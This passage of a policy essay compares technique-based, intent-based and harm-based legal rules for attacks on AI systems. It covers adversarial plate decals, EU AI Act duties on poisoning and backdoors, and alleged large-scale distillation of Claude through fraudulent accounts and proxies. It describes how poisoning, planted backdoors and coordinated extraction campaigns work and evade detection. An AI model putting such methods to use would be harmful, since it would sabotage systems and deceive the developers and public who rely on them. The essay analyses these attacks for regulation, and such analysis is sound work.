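The law doesn't cover people who do more harm by other means, such as someone who poisons a plate reader's training data or an official who misuses the records, like the officer in *Van Buren* who looked up a number plate for money. It also doesn't distinguish between a pattern that hides a plate and one that makes the software read somebody else's number, although the second could lead to an innocent driver being billed for a toll or visited by the police.

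### The duty to withstand an attack

Legislators can also respond to a technique by placing a duty on the company that built the target system. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act places one on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's credit or sort job applications. The provider is usually the developer and may also operate the system.

Under Article 15, a high-risk system must withstand attempts by unauthorised people to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must address poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial inputs, "confidentiality attacks" and flaws in the model. The attacker's aim is irrelevant, so the provider of a credit model must guard against a pattern of false answers whether it comes from a fraudster or from applicants protesting against automated lending.

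This arrangement especially suits poisoning and backdoors, because the duty applies even if nobody has found the attacker, and the provider is better placed than any customer to test the model. Nobody can be convicted under it, so it does not expose harmless attackers to jail as Florida's law does. It can still harm people indirectly, because a provider's defences may block outsiders who are checking a model for bias, and hardening a model can increase its errors for some groups. Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy and robustness, but a provider that checks only average accuracy could overlook those errors.

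The duty applies only to systems used for certain purposes, so it does not cover some damaging attacks. The Act's high-risk category for credit assessment excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The duty would therefore probably not apply to a bank's payment-screening model, even though an attacker could poison the model to make it block the payments of every customer in one district.

### Reporting harm, whatever its cause

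Article 73 of the same Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report "serious incidents" to the authorities. An event qualifies if the system's malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 if someone has died.

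The EU AI Act classes software that ranks emergency calls as high-risk. If an engineer's mistake in an update puts a call about a heart attack at the bottom of the queue and the caller dies, the provider must report it, although nobody meant any harm. If a saboteur plants a backdoor in the same software to delay ambulances to one neighbourhood, but the provider removes it before anyone uses the trigger, there is no serious incident to report under Article 73 because no ambulance was delayed.

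The authorities might learn more from the second event. If the backdoor came from a pre-trained component that other companies also use, their systems may still contain it. European cybersecurity rules may require a report in such a case, but under Article 73 alone those companies would not learn about the backdoor.

An advantage of a duty based on harm is that it doesn't affect researchers whose tests disturbed nobody. It also covers some harms that are not physical. If poisoning made a credit model reject applicants from one ethnic group, the provider might have to report a breach of the applicants' fundamental rights, even if no single applicant lost much money. But the provider first has to notice the harm and connect it to the system, which is difficult when the wrong decisions are scattered.

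### How copying differs from ordinary use

Few people would dispute that a backdoor in an ambulance system is an attack. Calling distillation an attack is more contentious, because developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and a rival can collect the answers it needs for distillation by asking questions like any other customer.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of copying the abilities of its model, Claude, through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic described all three campaigns as industrial in scale, though DeepSeek's share was only about 1 per cent of the total. Anthropic later accused a fourth company, Alibaba, of 28.8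 million interactions through 25,000 accounts in six weeks, according to Johnson's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026).

The totals are large, but the individual accounts were not especially busy. The Alibaba figures work out at about 27 interactions per account per day, which a programmer could easily reach in ordinary work. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns from the pattern across accounts. A single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data. Some prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer that was already complete. A rival can use these explanations to train a model to reason.

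The accounts also hid who was using them. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through proxy services that resell it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says this broke its terms of service and its regional restrictions.

Anthropic's evidence for blaming these companies includes network addresses, shared payment methods and request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which would be odd for an ordinary group of customers. But Anthropic is also the injured party, and its public account describes this evidence without reproducing the records. The number of exchanges also does not show how much they improved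 the copies.

In July, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable. He said the company had developed a platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection, but did not explain how the government knew.

Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that companies can buy conversations that other people have had with a model, and that this is harder to stop than direct querying. A copier could then train on the same kind of answers without opening an account, giving a false name or sending a prompt. If the false accounts are what make distillation an attack, buying conversations is not one, though it may be just as bad if the copying itself is the attack.

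### What would American legislators count as an attack?

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess extraction attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them.

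As introduced, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities in order to build or improve another model. The person must also have got round an access restriction, used false or unauthorised credentials, or broken terms of service that specifically forbid training another model on the closed model's answers. Officials may infer the purpose from circumstances such as the queries' volume, coordination, or timing relative to another model's development.

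The definition includes an objective but no motive, so it could cover both a military contractor and a university laboratory that wants to study how bias passes from one model to another. The definition also excludes training that complies with the owner's terms, so a company could change what counts as an attack by editing its terms.

The bill also distinguishes by nationality. It protects only American-owned models, and its measures target foreign "entities of concern", which include organisations based in China and Russia as well as any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack on an American model. A French student who trained a small model on Claude's answers in breach of the terms could therefore qualify, while an American student who did the same could not. The wording would allow the government to sanction the French student, though it would be unlikely to do so.

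Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but objects to this breadth. Terms of service are private contracts that change often and forbid many harmless things, so Maldonado would require both intentional account fraud and a systematic effort to extract a model's capabilities. Maldonado also wants explicit protection for academic research, open-source development and security testing. The government would have to publish a summary of the evidence against each organisation on the list, since it might otherwise rely on companies' unverified accusations.

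Maldonado's definition would cover the campaigns that Anthropic described but not a student who used their own account. It probably wouldn't cover a company that bought conversations from willing sellers. The bill as introduced might not cover that company either, because its three conditions concern how someone queried the model, and the company didn't query it.

Another bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, notes that NIST would first have to define these attacks and distinguish them from normal sharing among developers of open models. NIST's existing definition of model extraction would not be enough, because a company can train on a model's answers without recovering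 that model's architecture or parameters.

By mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese developer on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China recommended penalizing "illicit extraction".

### Is "attack" the right word?

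In its neutral sense, "attacker" covers both a company that secretly copies Claude against Anthropic's wishes and a protester who hides from face recognition. In a sanctions bill, the word has more serious consequences because it marks someone for punishment.

The best argument for calling distillation an attack is the deception involved. A customer who opens thousands of accounts under false names and replaces each one when the company closes it is behaving like an intruder. But the model does nothing unusual. It gives each account the sort of answer it gives everyone, and continues to work for other customers. The wrongs are the false identities and broken promises, which already count legally as fraud and breach of contract. Maldonado argues for regulating that conduct and leaving the technique alone, but considers "adversarial distillation" a real threat and doubts that existing laws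 can deal with it on this scale.

Another objection is that American AI companies built their own models largely from other people's work. In the July article, Johnson describes critics and lawsuits that accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of taking almost all of it without consent or payment. This makes it harder for these companies to argue that learning from somebody else's output without permission is theft in itself, though it doesn't excuse opening accounts under false names.

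### Harm to the company and harm to the public

A company whose model is copied loses some of its lead and perhaps some of its customers. Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, estimates that rivals can stay six to twelve months behind American companies for 5 to 10 per cent of the cost. If that is roughly right, the loss is large, but so far it falls on the company and its investors.

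Anthropic also claims that distillation endangers the public. It expects copies to lack its safeguards against helping with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and warns that foreign governments could use the copies for surveillance and military operations. The House Homeland Security Committee adds that, with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, users can remove the safeguards from a Chinese model that has downloadable parameters. It cites reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean banks in the autumn used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

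The people whose bank was breached are third parties, but blaming distillation for their losses would require showing that the model would have been less capable without the copied answers. A developer could train an equally dangerous model from scratch and release it the same way. Another could distil Claude and keep the copy behind strict safeguards, which would harm Anthropic just as much but put the public at little risk. Much of the danger comes from releasing a capable model that anyone can modify, so a rule aimed only at copying would address that danger indirectly.

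Anthropic also claims that DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer users away from such subjects. Those users are a different group of bystanders, and they would be worse off, though DeepSeek could presumably have written the training examples without Claude.

Other people benefit from the copies. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones. It expects this choice to hurt them later, once they depend on the models and the suppliers change their terms.

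Measures against distillation can also affect bystanders. According to Zhou, Anthropic stopped users in October from modifying conversation history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. Honest customers who edited that history lost a useful feature. Martindale reports that China has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models, and those could hurt companies that have never copied anything.

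### Four cases under three kinds of rule

The classification of the following cases depends on whether the rule is based on technique, intent or harm. A driver who pays every toll attaches Jordan's decal so that plate readers will not record their trips. A stalker attaches the same decal before driving to a former partner's street. A researcher tests it on their own car on a public road to help manufacturers build better readers. A foreign company trains a competing model on answers it collected from an American model through false accounts.

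The technique column uses Florida's current plate law and, in the last case, the extraction bill as introduced. The other two columns use simplified rules. The intent rule covers anyone who acts in order to injure or defraud somebody. This is narrower than the CFAA, where intent to gain access is often enough. The harm rule applies once a third party suffers serious harm, as in the European definition of a serious incident.

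| Case | Technique | Intent | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private driver | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Stalker | Covered, perhaps as a felony | Covered, if a prosecutor can prove the purpose | Covered only after the victim suffers serious harm |
| Researcher | Covered | Not covered | Not covered, unless the test seriously harms someone |
| Commercial copier | Covered, if the bill becomes law | Covered for the false accounts, but perhaps not for the copying | Not covered, unless someone traces serious harm to the copying |

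The rules based on technique cover all four people, including two who don't want to hurt anyone. The researcher cannot rely on the Justice Department's good-faith policy, because it concerns federal hacking charges, and the plate law has no exception for research.

The intent rule treats the driver and the stalker differently, but a police officer who stops either car will find the same decal. Unless the stalker has sent threats or told somebody about the plan, the officer may have no evidence of intent until the car reaches the victim's street. The harm rule requires no proof of intent, but it can't help the victim before the harm occurs.

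Florida's law partly combines these approaches, since using an obscuring device to help commit a crime is a felony and owning one is a misdemeanour. Legislators could go further and make the decal an offence only when someone uses it to commit a crime. Police would then have no reason to stop the private driver or the researcher, but they would also lose an early chance to stop the stalker. A neighbour who saw the car could still read and report its number, because the decal interferes only with machines.

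Under the harm rule, the result for the copier changes if losses to the operator count as harm. Anthropic could then complain as soon as it lost customers, without showing that the copy had endangered anyone else. A legislator who wants to protect the public from dangerous models would still need another rule that also covered models developed without copying.
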